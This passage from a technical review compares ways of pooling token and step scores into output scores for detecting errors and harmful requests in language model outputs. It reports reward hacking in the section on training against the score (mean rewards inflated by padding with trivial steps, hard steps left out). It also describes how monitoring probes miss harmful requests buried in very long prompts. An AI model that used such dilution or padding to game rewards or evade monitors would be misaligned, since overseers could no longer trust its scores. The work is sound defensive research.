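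The length of the window matters a lot. In *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Liu, Liu and Ran (2026) computed bottom 10% confidence with windows from 4 to 2,048 tokens, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model on three benchmarks of mathematics and general knowledge. The AUROC for telling correct solutions from incorrect ones fell as the windows grew, then rose again for the longest windows. A team that tried only a few medium lengths could therefore wrongly conclude that the rule doesn't work.

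Liu and colleagues also found that the 10% filter did not carry over to their setting. With 128 solutions per question, keeping the 10% with the highest bottom 10% confidence gave 73.3% accuracy on science and mathematics questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 81.7% for a plain majority vote. They suggest that the remaining solutions, about 13 compared with 51 in DeepConf, were too few for a reliable vote.

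Both papers found more information near the end of a solution than near the beginning. That makes sense for predicting whether the final answer is right, because the model is about to give that answer. It is less encouraging for finding a mid-proof error that does not affect later steps.

### What a step score means

The same rule can make sense for one kind of step score and fail for another, even if both range from 0 to 1. Process reward models, which score each step of a solution, are the clearest example. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of training labels for these models in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*.

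One kind of label marks whether the step itself is correct, as judged by a person or another language model. The other kind is an estimate of how likely the solution is to end with the right answer. It is made by Monte Carlo estimation, in which a model completes the solution several times from that step onwards (eight times in these experiments), and the label depends on how many completions reach the right answer.

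For scores that mean "this step is correct", the minimum or product is appropriate because one wrong step invalidates a proof. If four steps have scores of 0.99, 0.20, 0.99 and 0.99, the minimum is 0.20, while using only the last score gives 0.99 and misses the error.

When each score estimates whether the final answer will be right, the last score is more appropriate because it takes the whole solution into account. Suppose a model solves a hard problem correctly, with scores of 0.4, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0. On an easy problem, it makes a mistake at the end, and its scores are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5. The last score ranks the correct solution higher (1.0 against 0.5). The minimum (0.4 against 0.5) and the product (0.16 against 0.36) both rank it lower, because they penalise it for the problem looking hard at the start.

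Zhang and colleagues tested the three rules by having each reward model pick the best of eight solutions. In their comparison of training methods, the last score was clearly better for models trained on Monte Carlo labels, and the minimum and product were better for models trained on labels from people or a language model. This pattern is less consistent in their fuller results. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers over seven benchmarks for solutions from a 7-billion-parameter model.

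| Reward model | Labels | Last | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Monte Carlo | 64.1 | 64.2 | **64.5** |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | Monte Carlo | 63.9 | **64.2** | 63.4 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Monte Carlo | 63.1 | **64.9** | 63.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | Monte Carlo | **65.4** | 64.3 | 64.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Human | 64.7 | 64.9 | **65.6** |
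| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Monte Carlo, checked by a language model | 66.1 | **67.6** | 67.1 |

The last step's score was best for only one of the four reward models trained only on Monte Carlo labels, and for none of them when a 72-billion-parameter model wrote the solutions. The distinction between the two kinds of score is sound, but a reward model's training labels are not a reliable guide to which rule will work best in practice.

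Part of the reason may be that the minimum is sometimes the last score. For four of the reward models Zhang and colleagues examined, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions. The final step usually states the answer, so in those solutions the minimum mostly reflects the answer rather than the reasoning. Anyone who uses a minimum or maximum can check for this by counting how often the output score comes from each position.

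Picking the solution with the right answer is also a different task from finding a wrong step. Some solutions reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, which matters when reviewing a proof. On such solutions, the Qwen model trained on Monte Carlo labels from the Math-Shepherd dataset identified the wrong step 3.8% of the time, compared with 38.2% for the same base model trained on human labels. If the step scores don't reflect an error, no rule for combining them can reveal it, so selecting proofs requires scores based on whether each step is correct.

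### When a model trains against the score

If developers use the output score as a reward in training, the model that writes the outputs may learn to raise the score without improving its work.

Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026) compared the mean and the minimum under these conditions in *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice medical exam questions without giving it the correct answers. For each question, the model wrote 32 solutions, and a medical process reward model estimated the probability that each step was correct. Each solution's reward was either the mean or the minimum of these probabilities, with everything else unchanged.

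Using the minimum step score as the reward raised accuracy 8.5 percentage points above that of the untrained model, although the reward never rose above about 0.75. Using the mean raised the reward almost to its maximum of 1.0, but accuracy ended 0.9 points below where it had started.

The mean is easy to inflate by adding trivial steps. A solution whose three steps score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9 has a mean of 0.67. Adding seven trivial steps that each score 1.0 would raise the mean to 0.90 without fixing the bad step, but the minimum would stay at 0.2. Fan and colleagues think this dilution probably explains their result.

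Taking the minimum still leaves loopholes. Without a further rule, training could favour solutions with good steps but no usable answer, so Fan and colleagues gave such solutions a reward of zero. A model might also raise the minimum by leaving out a difficult step, since a missing step has no score. Developers who train on a selector's score should therefore keep sending some low-risk outputs to reviewers to check that the score is still as reliable as it was.

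### Matching the rule to the error

If a team doesn't know what errors will look like, the mean of the top few scores is a reasonable default. It performs well in the 100-step calculation and in the ablation, where it does about as well as the maximum overall. A team with some known errors can look at the step scores for those errors and choose a rule that fits their pattern.

| Pattern in the step scores | Suitable rule | Main risk |
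|---|---|---|
| One step is very unusual | Maximum | One harmless oddity can decide the score |
| A few separate steps are unusual | Mean of the top $k$ | A single error shrinks if $k$ is too large |
| Several neighbouring steps or tokens are unusual | Worst window | Results depend on the window length |
| More than a tenth of the units are unusual, and a few scores are unreliable | 0.9 quantile | Shorter errors hardly register |
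| The whole output is slightly off | Mean | A local error disappears, and padding improves the score |
| An early error affects everything up to the end | Last score or tail window | Errors that do not spread go unnoticed |
| Scores are probabilities that each step is correct, and one is very low | Minimum | Many moderate doubts count no more than one |
| Scores are probabilities that each step is correct, and many are moderately low | Product | Long outputs look worse than short ones |
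| Scores estimate whether the final answer will be right | Last score | Faulty reasoning with a right answer passes |

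## Learning how to pool from examples

Choosing a fixed pooling rule means guessing how errors will look. A team with enough trusted outputs, or enough outputs that people have marked right or wrong, can instead train a detector to weight each token. These methods pool hidden states, features computed from them, or token scores. None of the methods below requires anyone to mark where an error is.

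### Attention pooling

Attention pooling replaces the plain average of hidden states with a weighted average. It resembles the attention inside a language model, but uses a learned vector $w$, called the query, that stays the same for every output:

1. The dot product $w^{\top}h_t$ gives each token a relevance score.
2. A softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

$$\alpha_t=\frac{\exp(\beta\,w^{\top}h_t)}{\sum_{s=1}^{T}\exp(\beta\,w^{\top}h_s)}$$

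3. A classifier or a distance measure turns the weighted average $\sum_t\alpha_t h_t$ into the output score.

The number $\beta$ controls how sharply the softmax favours high relevance scores. At $\beta=0$ every token has weight $1/T$, which is mean pooling. As $\beta$ grows, the token with the highest relevance score takes nearly all the weight, so the result approaches that of taking a maximum.

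Suppose one token has a relevance score of 6 and all the others score 0. The table shows that token's weight.

| $\beta$ | 100 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.0003 | 0.000001 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.007 | 0.00002 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.0004 |
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.14 |

Attention pooling can therefore still dilute a local signal. For the token to get half the total weight, $\beta$ times its lead over the others must be about $\ln T$, which is 4.6 for 100 tokens, 8.0 for 3,000 and 13.8 for a million. This requirement is much weaker than the one mean pooling imposes, but a detector trained on short texts may not meet it on long ones.

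Many detectors add a second learned vector, $v$, and compute $\sum_t\alpha_t v^{\top}h_t$. The query determines each token's weight, $\alpha_t$, and $v$ determines the token's score, $v^{\top}h_t$.

### AP-OOD: training on trusted outputs alone

AP-OOD, the method that Hofmann and colleagues propose, can learn its weights without any labelled errors. It starts from the fact that a squared Mahalanobis distance is a sum over $D$ directions:

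$$(\bar h-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\bar h-\mu)=\sum_{j=1}^{D}\left(w_j^{\top}\bar h-w_j^{\top}\mu\right)^2$$

Each $w_j$ can be an eigenvector of the covariance matrix, divided by the standard deviation along that eigenvector. Each term is then the squared distance, in standard deviations, between the output's average and the reference mean along that eigenvector.

AP-OOD keeps the sum but gives each direction its own weighted average, with $w_j$ also serving as the query:

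$$d^2=\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left(w_j^{\top}\sum_{t}\alpha_{jt}h_t-m_j\right)^2$$

Here $m_j$ is the corresponding value computed over the tokens of all trusted outputs together. When $\beta=0$, $M=D$ and the outputs have equal length, the formula reduces to the mean-pooled Mahalanobis distance.

Training adjusts the vectors $w_j$ to make the average $d^2$ of trusted outputs small, while the language model stays fixed. Setting every $w_j$ to zero would achieve that trivially, so the training loss also subtracts $\sum_j\log\lVert w_j\rVert^2$, which penalizes very short vectors. An output that breaks the pattern common to trusted outputs should then get a large distance.

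The earlier two-token example, in which normal and abnormal sequences have the same mean, shows how this works. Training moves a single query to one of the two places where normal tokens lie, say (1, 1). A token's weight here depends on its distance from the query rather than on a dot product. In a normal sequence, the token near (1, 1) gets almost all the weight, so the weighted average also lies near (1, 1) and its dot product with the query is about 2. In an abnormal sequence, the tokens near (−1, 1) and (1, −1) are about equally far from the query, so they are weighted about equally. Their average lies near (0, 0), and its dot product with the query is about 0.

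AP-OOD succeeds here because an expected token is missing, but it can miss a wrong step in an otherwise normal output. If we add a token at (−1, 1) to a normal sequence, the token near (1, 1) still gets about 98% of the weight at $\beta=1$. The dot product drops only from 2.00 to 1.96, less than the ordinary variation between normal sequences. With hundreds of queries, one might respond to the extra token, but training on normal data does not guarantee it.

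Hofmann and colleagues tested AP-OOD on summarisation and translation. They set each threshold so that 95% of normal sequences passed, then counted how many sequences from other datasets also passed. They call this share a false positive rate because they treat normal sequences as the positive class. In the terms used here, it is the percentage of unusual sequences that the detector misses:

| Task and text scored | Mean-pooled Mahalanobis | Best competing method | AP-OOD |
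|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation, input articles | 39.69 | 27.84 | 4.67 |
| Summarisation, generated summaries | 41.51 | 32.33 | 16.26 |
| Translation, input sentences | 80.49 | 80.27 | 75.25 |
| Translation, generated translations | 84.28 | 77.08 | 70.37 |

The most impressive result, the drop from 27.84% to 4.67%, is for the summariser's input articles. For its summaries, which are closer to what a review system would score, the miss rate fell by about half. On translation, AP-OOD still missed most of the unusual sequences.

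The miss rate depended heavily on $\beta$, which controls the weighting. On generated summaries, it was 59.5% at $\beta=0$, 16.6% at 0.5 and 18.3% at 2. On input articles, it was 58.6% at 0, 4.0% at 0.25 and 18.2% at 2, so very sharp weights did worse than moderate ones. The $\beta=0$ version also did worse than an ordinary Mahalanobis distance, perhaps because it used fewer directions, so these figures somewhat exaggerate the benefit of moving away from the mean.

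These experiments don't test local error detection, because every unusual sequence came from another dataset, such as Reddit posts or summaries of casual dialogues, and probably differed from the reference throughout. When Hofmann and colleagues inspected the attention weights for four of these outputs, they found it hard to trace the unusualness to one token or a small group. The weights would therefore be of little help to a reviewer looking for the faulty line.

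Hofmann and colleagues trained AP-OOD only on normal data, but they chose $\beta$ and the number of queries by testing on unrelated web text. A team that has no known errors to test on could do the same, though the best settings for detecting unrelated text may not be the best for detecting a wrong step.

### Learning from labels on whole outputs

A test suite shows that a program fails, and a referee may reject a proof without marking every faulty line. Multiple-instance learning trains a detector from such labels. It treats an output as a "bag" of units, each with an unknown label $y_t$ that is 1 if the unit is wrong and 0 if it is right. The known label of the bag is

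$$Y=\max_t y_t$$

so one wrong unit is enough to make the output wrong, and every unit of a correct output is right. This suits proofs well. It is less suitable when the fault is a missing case, or when two claims contradict each other although either could be true alone.

Niu, Haddadi and Pang (2025), in *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection*, apply this idea to false answers. In their method, HaMI, a small neural network scores every token, and the output score is the average of roughly the top 10% of token scores. This is the top-$k$ mean from the previous section, but the token scores are now trained for it. If $S^{+}$ is the output score of a wrong answer and $S^{-}$ that of a correct one, training minimises

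$$1-S^{+}+S^{-}$$

plus a penalty for large jumps between the scores of neighbouring tokens.

The $S^{-}$ term addresses a weakness of novelty scores, which can be high for tokens that are unusual but correct, such as a rare name. In a correct answer, the highest-scoring tokens are false alarms. Training lowers their scores, so the network can learn which unusual tokens are not errors.

Niu and colleagues compared HaMI's token selection with using only the last token, on two question sets and two models. Token selection raised AUROC from 0.890 to 0.897, 0.804 to 0.826, 0.873 to 0.903, and 0.825 to 0.837. These gains are small, but the answers averaged only 10 to 17.5 tokens, so the last token was never far from the error.

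The 10% rule could hide a short error in a long output. In a 3,000-token proof, it averages the 301 highest token scores. If a wrong sentence has 50 tokens, at least 251 of the selected tokens come from outside that sentence.

A detector trained on whole-output labels can also learn to recognise hard questions instead of errors, as some of the probes discussed earlier seem to do.

### The largest value of each learned feature

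Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, use the same kind of labels but pool features instead of token scores. Their detector first turns each hidden state $h_t$ into 256 features with a shared layer of learned weights, then keeps the largest value of each feature across the output:

$$u_{tj}=\max(0,\,W_j^{\top}h_t),\qquad v_j=\max_t u_{tj}$$

The output score is a weighted sum of the $v_j$. Different features can reach their maximum at different tokens, so the score can combine evidence from several parts of an answer, whereas taking the highest token score would use only one token.

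The two-token example, where a maximum over raw coordinates fails, shows why features should be computed before pooling. A feature that computes $\max(0,\,x-y)$ is near 0 for both normal tokens, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), but near 2 for the abnormal token, (1, −1), so its maximum separates the two kinds of sequence. Its average would also separate them, but would shrink as more normal tokens were added.

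Fujikawa and Sato tested three language models on four sets of short-answer questions. Max pooling of features beat mean pooling in all twelve combinations of model and question set, raising AUROC by an average of 0.015 to 0.021, depending on the model. When they pooled the raw hidden states first and applied the network afterwards, max pooling did worse than mean pooling in nine of the twelve. The order changed the AUROC of mean pooling by at most 0.002.

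This helps explain why max pooling has had mixed results. Taking the maximum of each raw coordinate combines values from unrelated tokens into a vector that may not resemble any real hidden state. The maximum is much more useful when the features respond to something meaningful within a token.

The short answers averaged 6 to 35 tokens. For a harder test, Fujikawa and Sato used LongFact, a set of prompts that ask for detailed factual answers, with limits of 256 and 1,024 tokens.

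| Model and token limit | Average length | Last token | HaMI | Mean of features | Maximum of features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, 256 | 188 | 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.768 | 0.781 |
| Llama-8B, 1,024 | 391 | 0.748 | 0.818 | 0.851 | 0.861 |
| Mistral-12B, 256 | 237 | 0.619 | 0.672 | 0.669 | 0.750 |
| Mistral-12B, 1,024 | 922 | 0.669 | 0.716 | 0.728 | 0.849 |
| Llama-70B, 256 | 241 | 0.655 | 0.730 | 0.753 | 0.781 |
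| Llama-70B, 1,024 | 983 | 0.720 | 0.783 | 0.742 | 0.788 |

Max pooling does best in every row, and for Mistral at the higher limit it beats mean pooling by a large margin (0.849 against 0.728). This is the most direct evidence so far that learned max pooling helps with long outputs.

It still has weaknesses. At the 1,024-token limit, the training data contained only 69 wrong answers for Mistral and 35 for Llama-70B. The layer that computes the features for Llama-70B has about two million weights (8,192 × 256), so with 35 wrong answers, the results could depend heavily on chance. GPT-5 mini also judged the long answers without references. Because each answer covered several topics, a wrong one may have contained more than one false claim.

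The AUROCs rise with the token limit in nearly every column. The prompts and the share of wrong answers also changed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length, and the rise does not rule out dilution.

### Why averaging can weaken the training signal

Fujikawa and Sato also give a mathematical reason to prefer the maximum. A detector learns by following the gradient, which tells it how a small change in each weight would change the output score. Suppose only $s$ of an output's $T$ tokens activate a feature. Under mean pooling, each of those tokens contributes to the gradient with a weight of $1/T$, so the total is proportional to $s/T$. Under max pooling, the selected token contributes with its full weight. The ratio of the squared gradient lengths is therefore at least of the order of

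$$\left(\frac{T}{s}\right)^2$$

With 10 informative tokens out of 1,000, the gradient's norm is roughly 100 times larger for max pooling than for mean pooling, and its squared norm is roughly 10,000 times larger.

The proof assumes that every feature is exactly zero on every uninformative token, and it covers only wrong outputs. Real features also respond to harmless tokens, which causes false alarms when pooling takes the maximum, and the theorem does not account for these.

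A larger gradient does not guarantee faster learning either. Fujikawa and Sato trained with Adam, an optimiser that rescales gradients according to their recent size and may therefore cancel part of the difference. The theorem supports the view that averaging weakens a sparse signal, but the test results are better evidence that the maximum makes a better detector.

### One harmful request in a very long prompt

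Google DeepMind encountered an extreme form of dilution while building detectors to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes prompts with a harmful request before, after or among large amounts of ordinary code. The harmless long prompts used for comparison averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In a prompt that long, a 100-token request would have about 1/9,000 of the weight in an average.

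The team wanted to train only on short prompts because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. They therefore needed a pooling method that would still work on far longer text, and they tried two alternatives to attention pooling.

MultiMax gives each token several learned scores, takes the highest value of each, and adds these maxima:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{H}\max_t\, v_k^{\top}y_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the hidden state after a small neural network transforms it, and $H$ is the number of learned scores. Each maximum does not depend on how many other tokens there are, so added code cannot dilute it.

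The maximum of rolling means computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten neighbouring tokens, then takes the highest of these averages. A single odd token therefore has less influence, unless the attention weights in its window heavily favour it.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of linear token scores | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention pooling | 87.88% | 0.0% |
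| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Maximum of rolling means | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention pooling, also trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% |

Attention pooling flagged none of the harmless long prompts and missed nearly nine in ten attacks. According to the paper, the team replaced it for the opposite reason, that it overtriggers on long contexts, meaning that it flags too many harmless prompts. Overtriggering could happen if the softmax put most of its weight on a harmless token that resembled part of an attack. We would expect missed attacks if an attack token's lead over other tokens is large enough in a short prompt but gets lost among a million tokens. Training on long prompts largely fixed the missed attacks, so the failure came from the change in length rather than from attention pooling itself.

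MultiMax raises too many false alarms in these results. It flagged 0.3% of ordinary short prompts but 7.76% of long ones, because a longer text has more chances to contain a harmless token with a high score. A version with 20 learned scores flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. Rolling means detected slightly less but raised far fewer false alarms, and the team selected that detector for its further experiments.

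The results in the table also depend on the detectors' thresholds. The team set these on short prompts and counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. A lower threshold for long prompts might have caught some of the attacks that mean pooling and attention pooling missed, so the table does not show how well each detector ranks long prompts.

All of these detectors were trained on labelled attacks to classify user prompts, not to find errors in what a model writes. A request for help with an attack also differs in subject from the code around it, whereas a misquoted theorem is about the same subject as the rest of the proof. The experiment provides good evidence about how pooling behaves as text gets longer, but little evidence about whether a wrong step would produce a high token score.

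Plain attention pooling did at least as well as the new designs when training and test data were similar. Its median AUROC on a set of ordinary classification tasks was 0.983, compared with 0.970 to 0.979 for the versions based on MultiMax and rolling means.

### When the answer depends on the whole text

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) found that maximum pooling can be the wrong choice. They trained probes on the hidden states of Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations, such as requests for medical advice, in which a model's response could lead to serious harm. They used synthetic training data and tested the probes on six other datasets, including medical dialogues and requests written to provoke harmful answers.

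Attention pooling, a related softmax-weighted average, and the plain mean performed best, with similar results. Using only the last token consistently performed badly. The maximum token score and the maximum of 40-token rolling means were also weaker, except on one set of medical dialogues, where they nearly matched the best methods.

McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of its words. Their best probe flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but stopped flagging it when they removed the word "emergency". A rule that keeps only the highest-scoring token is even more sensitive to such words, because the rest of the sentence cannot lower the score. In the medical dialogues, specific words may have been enough to determine the stakes.

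The opposite failure also occurred. One test prompt asked for a three-day itinerary for Barcelona and then for instructions on harassing people in the street. The harmless first part lowered the attention probe's score, which looks like dilution within a single prompt.

Detecting whether an output contains a wrong step seems closer to the Gemini task than to this one, since one wrong step is enough. But recognising that a step is wrong may require the whole context, and a token's hidden state can supply only the context before it. If the evidence comes later, as when a conclusion contradicts an earlier assumption, the detector must either give the later token a high score or combine information from both places.

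### What to use with no, few or many labels

Without labelled errors, averaging the highest few unit scores is the simplest choice. AP-OOD is worth trying if the archive of trusted outputs is very large, since Hofmann and colleagues trained it on 100,000 sequences. When they used 10,000, versions with few directions and many queries per direction overfitted. The two-token example suggests that AP-OOD may miss a wrong step added to a normal output, so a team would also need to test this.

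With a few dozen labelled outputs, a linear probe on the mean is a safer starting point than a learned weighting. In McKenzie and colleagues' experiment, the mean did best with small training sets, and attention pooling overtook it only with more data. Adding 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would run also improved results.

A linear probe trained on averages can still produce local scores, because its direction can also be applied to single tokens. The Gemini team tested this by training a probe on averages, then smoothing its token scores and taking the highest. The share of long attacks it missed fell from 99.13% to 1.73%, but false alarms on harmless long prompts rose from 0.5% to 13.55%, so the threshold should be reset using good outputs of realistic length. The method also works only if the average contained enough of the error for the probe to find the right direction,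 so the labelled outputs should be short or cut down to the passage around the error.

With hundreds of wrong outputs or more, pooling learned features by their maximum is a strong option. Fujikawa and Sato trained on up to 4,000 short answers per dataset, and their detector scored thousands of answers per second. Rolling means are a sensible alternative if the maximum flags too many harmless oddities. The mean of the same features is still worth comparing, because it will perform better if errors affect most of the output.

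More labels do not help if they come from the wrong kind of error. Hofmann and colleagues trained AP-OOD for translation with 100,000 examples of unusual web text. It then missed 14% of translated Koran passages, down from 80%, but 97% of legal texts, up from 88%.

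## Making long and short outputs comparable

An output with 200 steps has 20 times as many opportunities to produce a high score by chance as one with 10. Any rule that keeps only the highest step score, or the top three, will therefore tend to rank long outputs above short ones, even when all of them are correct.

### False alarms grow with length

Suppose a selector flags an output if any step crosses a threshold, and each good step has a 1% chance of crossing it. If the steps are independent, a good output with $T$ steps has probability $0.99^T$ of staying below the threshold at every step, so the selector flags it with probability $1-0.99^T$.

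| Steps | Good outputs flagged |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 50 | 39.5% |
| 200 | 86.6% |

In an archive with equal numbers of good 10-step and 200-step outputs, about nine in ten false alarms would come from the long ones.

Averaging has the opposite bias, because the mean of ten normal step scores varies more than the mean of fifty. Extreme means therefore come mostly from short outputs. If step scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a threshold of 0.5 on the mean flags 5.7% of good 10-step outputs but about 0.02% of good 50-step ones.

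### Thresholds that depend on length

The simplest correction is to sort trusted outputs into bands by length and give each band its own threshold, such as the score that 5% of its trusted outputs exceed. This works for any output score and needs no assumptions about independence. With 100 trusted outputs in a band, though, the true false positive rate could easily be two percentage points higher or lower than intended. Wide bands also leave some length bias. In a band covering 50 to 200 steps, a 5% threshold might flag 2% of the shortest good outputs and 8% of the longest.

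A selector that uses the maximum can instead calculate a threshold for each length. To flag a share $\alpha$ of good outputs, it should let each good step cross the threshold with probability

$$1-(1-\alpha)^{1/T}$$

For $\alpha=5\%$, this is 0.103% at 50 steps and 0.0256% at 200. If step scores are normally distributed, the thresholds are 3.08 and 3.47 standard deviations, compared with 2.57 at ten steps. An error that shifts one step's score by 6 standard deviations would still be easy to detect at any of these lengths. A shift of 4 standard deviations would put the step over the threshold 92% of the time in a 10-step output, 82% at 50 steps and 70% at 200. Keeping the false positive rate equal across lengths therefore means missing more weak errors in long outputs.

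The same idea gives a score for ranking outputs of different lengths. Let $p$ be the chance that a good step scores at least as high as the output's highest-scoring step. The chance that a good output of $T$ steps contains such a step is $1-(1-p)^T$. With $p=0.001$, this chance is 4.9% for 50 steps and 18% for 200, so the shorter output is more suspicious.

### Subtracting the length trend

A third option is to fit a line that predicts the output score from the logarithm of length, then rank outputs by how far they lie above it. The logarithm suits outputs scored by their maximum step score because the average maximum of $T$ normal scores grows slowly, from 1.5 at 10 steps to 2.2 at 50 and 2.7 at 200. A maximum of 3.5 is therefore 2.0 above average for a 10-step output but only about 0.75 above average for a 200-step one.

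The regression of score on length should be fitted to trusted outputs only. If errors are more common in long outputs, a line fitted to all outputs would treat part of the errors' effect on the score as a normal effect of length. Regression also corrects only the average score. The mean of $T$ independent step scores has the same average at every length, but its spread shrinks as $T$ grows, so regression doesn't help. Multiplying that mean by $\sqrt{T}$ corrects the spread.

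In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of correction on scores based on a model's token probabilities. They fitted a straight line to uncertainty against length and kept the residual, the part of the score that length does not predict. The total negative log-probability rose with length, and dividing it by length reversed the trend instead of removing it. The average entropy also fell as length increased.

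The table shows the average change in the prediction rejection ratio, which, as before, is 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. The results for summaries and school mathematics use a variant described below.

| Uncertainty score | Translation (COMET quality score) | News summaries | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total negative log-probability | +0.09 | +0.03 | 0.00 |
| Average per token | +0.05 | +0.01 | +0.09 |
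| Average token entropy | +0.08 | +0.01 | +0.08 |
| Disagreement among sampled outputs | 0.00 | +0.03 | 0.00 |

Some individual gains were large. For Llama 3.1 8B translating Russian into English, average token entropy went from 0.41 to 0.59 on the 2014 test set. Quadratic and cubic curves were not consistently better than a straight line.

### P-values from trusted outputs

The per-step threshold needs to know how often good steps reach very high scores, and a normal distribution may badly underestimate this. Trusted outputs can supply the answer directly. If $n$ trusted units of the same kind are available, the p-value of a new unit with score $s$ is

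$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of trusted units scoring at least } s}{n+1}$$

If four of 999 trusted steps score at least as high as a new step, the new step's p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.005. A p-value means the same thing for a line of code as for a sentence, so a selector can compare each unit with trusted units of the same kind and still combine the results.

The p-value cannot be lower than $1/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of trusted steps of the same kind. A selector needs about 3,900 such steps to reach the 0.0256% required for a 200-step output. With only 100, even the strangest step gets a p-value of about 0.01, which is unremarkable among 200 steps.

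### Higher criticism

The lowest p-value ignores every other unit, so it can miss an error that makes several units moderately unusual. Higher criticism, mentioned earlier as a test for rare, weak signals, compares the number of low p-values with the number that chance would produce. Sort the p-values of an output's $n$ units from lowest to highest and call the $j$-th one $p_{(j)}$. In the version that Kashtan and Kipnis (2024) use in *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text*, the statistic is

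$$HC=\max_{1\le j\le \gamma n}\;\sqrt{n}\,\frac{j/n-p_{(j)}}{\sqrt{\frac{j}{n}\left(1-\frac{j}{n}\right)}}$$

The fraction $\gamma$ limits the search to the lowest p-values. Kashtan and Kipnis set it to 0.25, but the small example below uses 0.5.

Take ten units with p-values 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.25, 0.38, 0.47, 0.59, 0.70, 0.82 and 0.94.

| $j$ | $p_{(j)}$ | $j/n$ | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.95 |
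| 2 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.3 | **1.86** |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.5 | 0.76 |

By chance, about 3% of p-values should be 0.03 or lower, but here 30% are. The statistic is 1.86, and slightly under 5% of good ten-unit outputs would reach that value if their units were independent. The lowest p-value alone is weaker evidence, because 9.6% of good ten-unit outputs have a p-value of 0.01 or lower.

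The position of the maximum also identifies the suspicious units. Here it is $j=3$, so the selector would show a reviewer the three units with p-values of 0.03 or lower. The threshold for a high value still depends on $n$, so it should be set using simulations or trusted outputs of similar length.

This version is seriously limited for local errors because its $j$-th value cannot exceed $\sqrt{j/(1-j/n)}$, even if the $j$ lowest p-values are all zero. In a 60-step proof with one wrong step, that step can contribute at most about 1.01. Significance at the 5% level for that length requires about 2.15, which takes roughly five very low p-values. The original version of the statistic divides by $\sqrt{p_{(j)}(1-p_{(j)})}$ instead, so it can respond to a single extreme unit, but one harmless but unusual unit can also dominate it. For one misquoted theorem scored as one step, the lowest p-value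 with a length correction is the better choice. Higher criticism suits errors that affect several units, such as a wrong sentence scored token by token.

Li and colleagues built a related watermark test that ignores the most extreme p-values to keep the results stable. They proved that it can detect signals as rare as the best possible test can, even when the share of tokens carrying the signal is unknown. For a 10,000-token text where the most likely next word typically has a probability of about 84%, their theory puts the smallest detectable share at roughly 2.5% of tokens, compared with 6.3% for tests that add up token scores. These figures are only a guide because the theory describes growth rates.

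### Finding edited sentences in machine-written articles

Kashtan and Kipnis used higher criticism to find human edits in articles written by GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. They scored each sentence by its log-perplexity, the average negative log-probability that a smaller model (GPT-2 or Phi-2) assigned to the sentence's tokens. Human-written sentences tended to score higher.

Sentence length also affects the unit score. Later tokens are easier to predict, so longer sentences have lower average perplexity. Kashtan and Kipnis therefore compared each sentence with machine-written sentences of the same length. They left out sentences of about ten tokens or fewer, because perplexity was useless for them, and scored only the first 50 tokens of very long ones.

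In one test, they inserted sentences from real Wikipedia articles into machine-written versions that averaged about 180 sentences. In every configuration, higher criticism detected the altered articles more accurately than the lowest p-value. It also clearly beat a classifier trained on one embedding of the whole article, as we would expect if a single vector dilutes a few inserted sentences.

Kashtan and Kipnis also asked a human editor to revise 18 machine-written biographies of 51 to 80 sentences, changing between 10% and 29% of the sentences. The edited version always had the higher statistic. With Phi-2 and a 5% threshold set by simulating independent sentences, the test detected 12 of the 18 edited biographies but also flagged three of the unedited ones, when about one was expected. With GPT-2, it detected six and raised no false alarms. The lowest p-value, corrected for the number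 of sentences, detected none, because most lengths had only around a hundred reference sentences and no p-value could be low enough after that correction.

For edited articles, the method lists the sentences whose p-values are at or below the one where the maximum occurs. The list can include machine-written sentences, so Kashtan and Kipnis suggest checking it by hand or with another method.

### Dependence between steps

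The calculations so far assume independent units. Kashtan and Kipnis cite theoretical work showing that dependence between nearby sentences has little effect on the thresholds for higher criticism, while other kinds of dependence can make the test less sensitive. They recommend setting the threshold from complete machine-written documents, which contain whatever dependence real text has.

An offset shared by all steps of an output is a more serious problem. If it accounts for a tenth of each step's variance, as in the earlier example, the corrected per-step threshold still flags about 4.7% of good 200-step outputs, close to the intended 5%. The offset affects higher criticism more because it lowers many p-values at once. A good 200-step output whose offset is one standard deviation above average will have a statistic of about 2.6, above the 2.15 that was significant for the biographies. About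 16% of good outputs have an offset at least that high, so a threshold simulated for independent steps would flag far too many of them. Subtracting each output's average first, as suggested earlier, avoids this but also removes part of any error that affects most steps.

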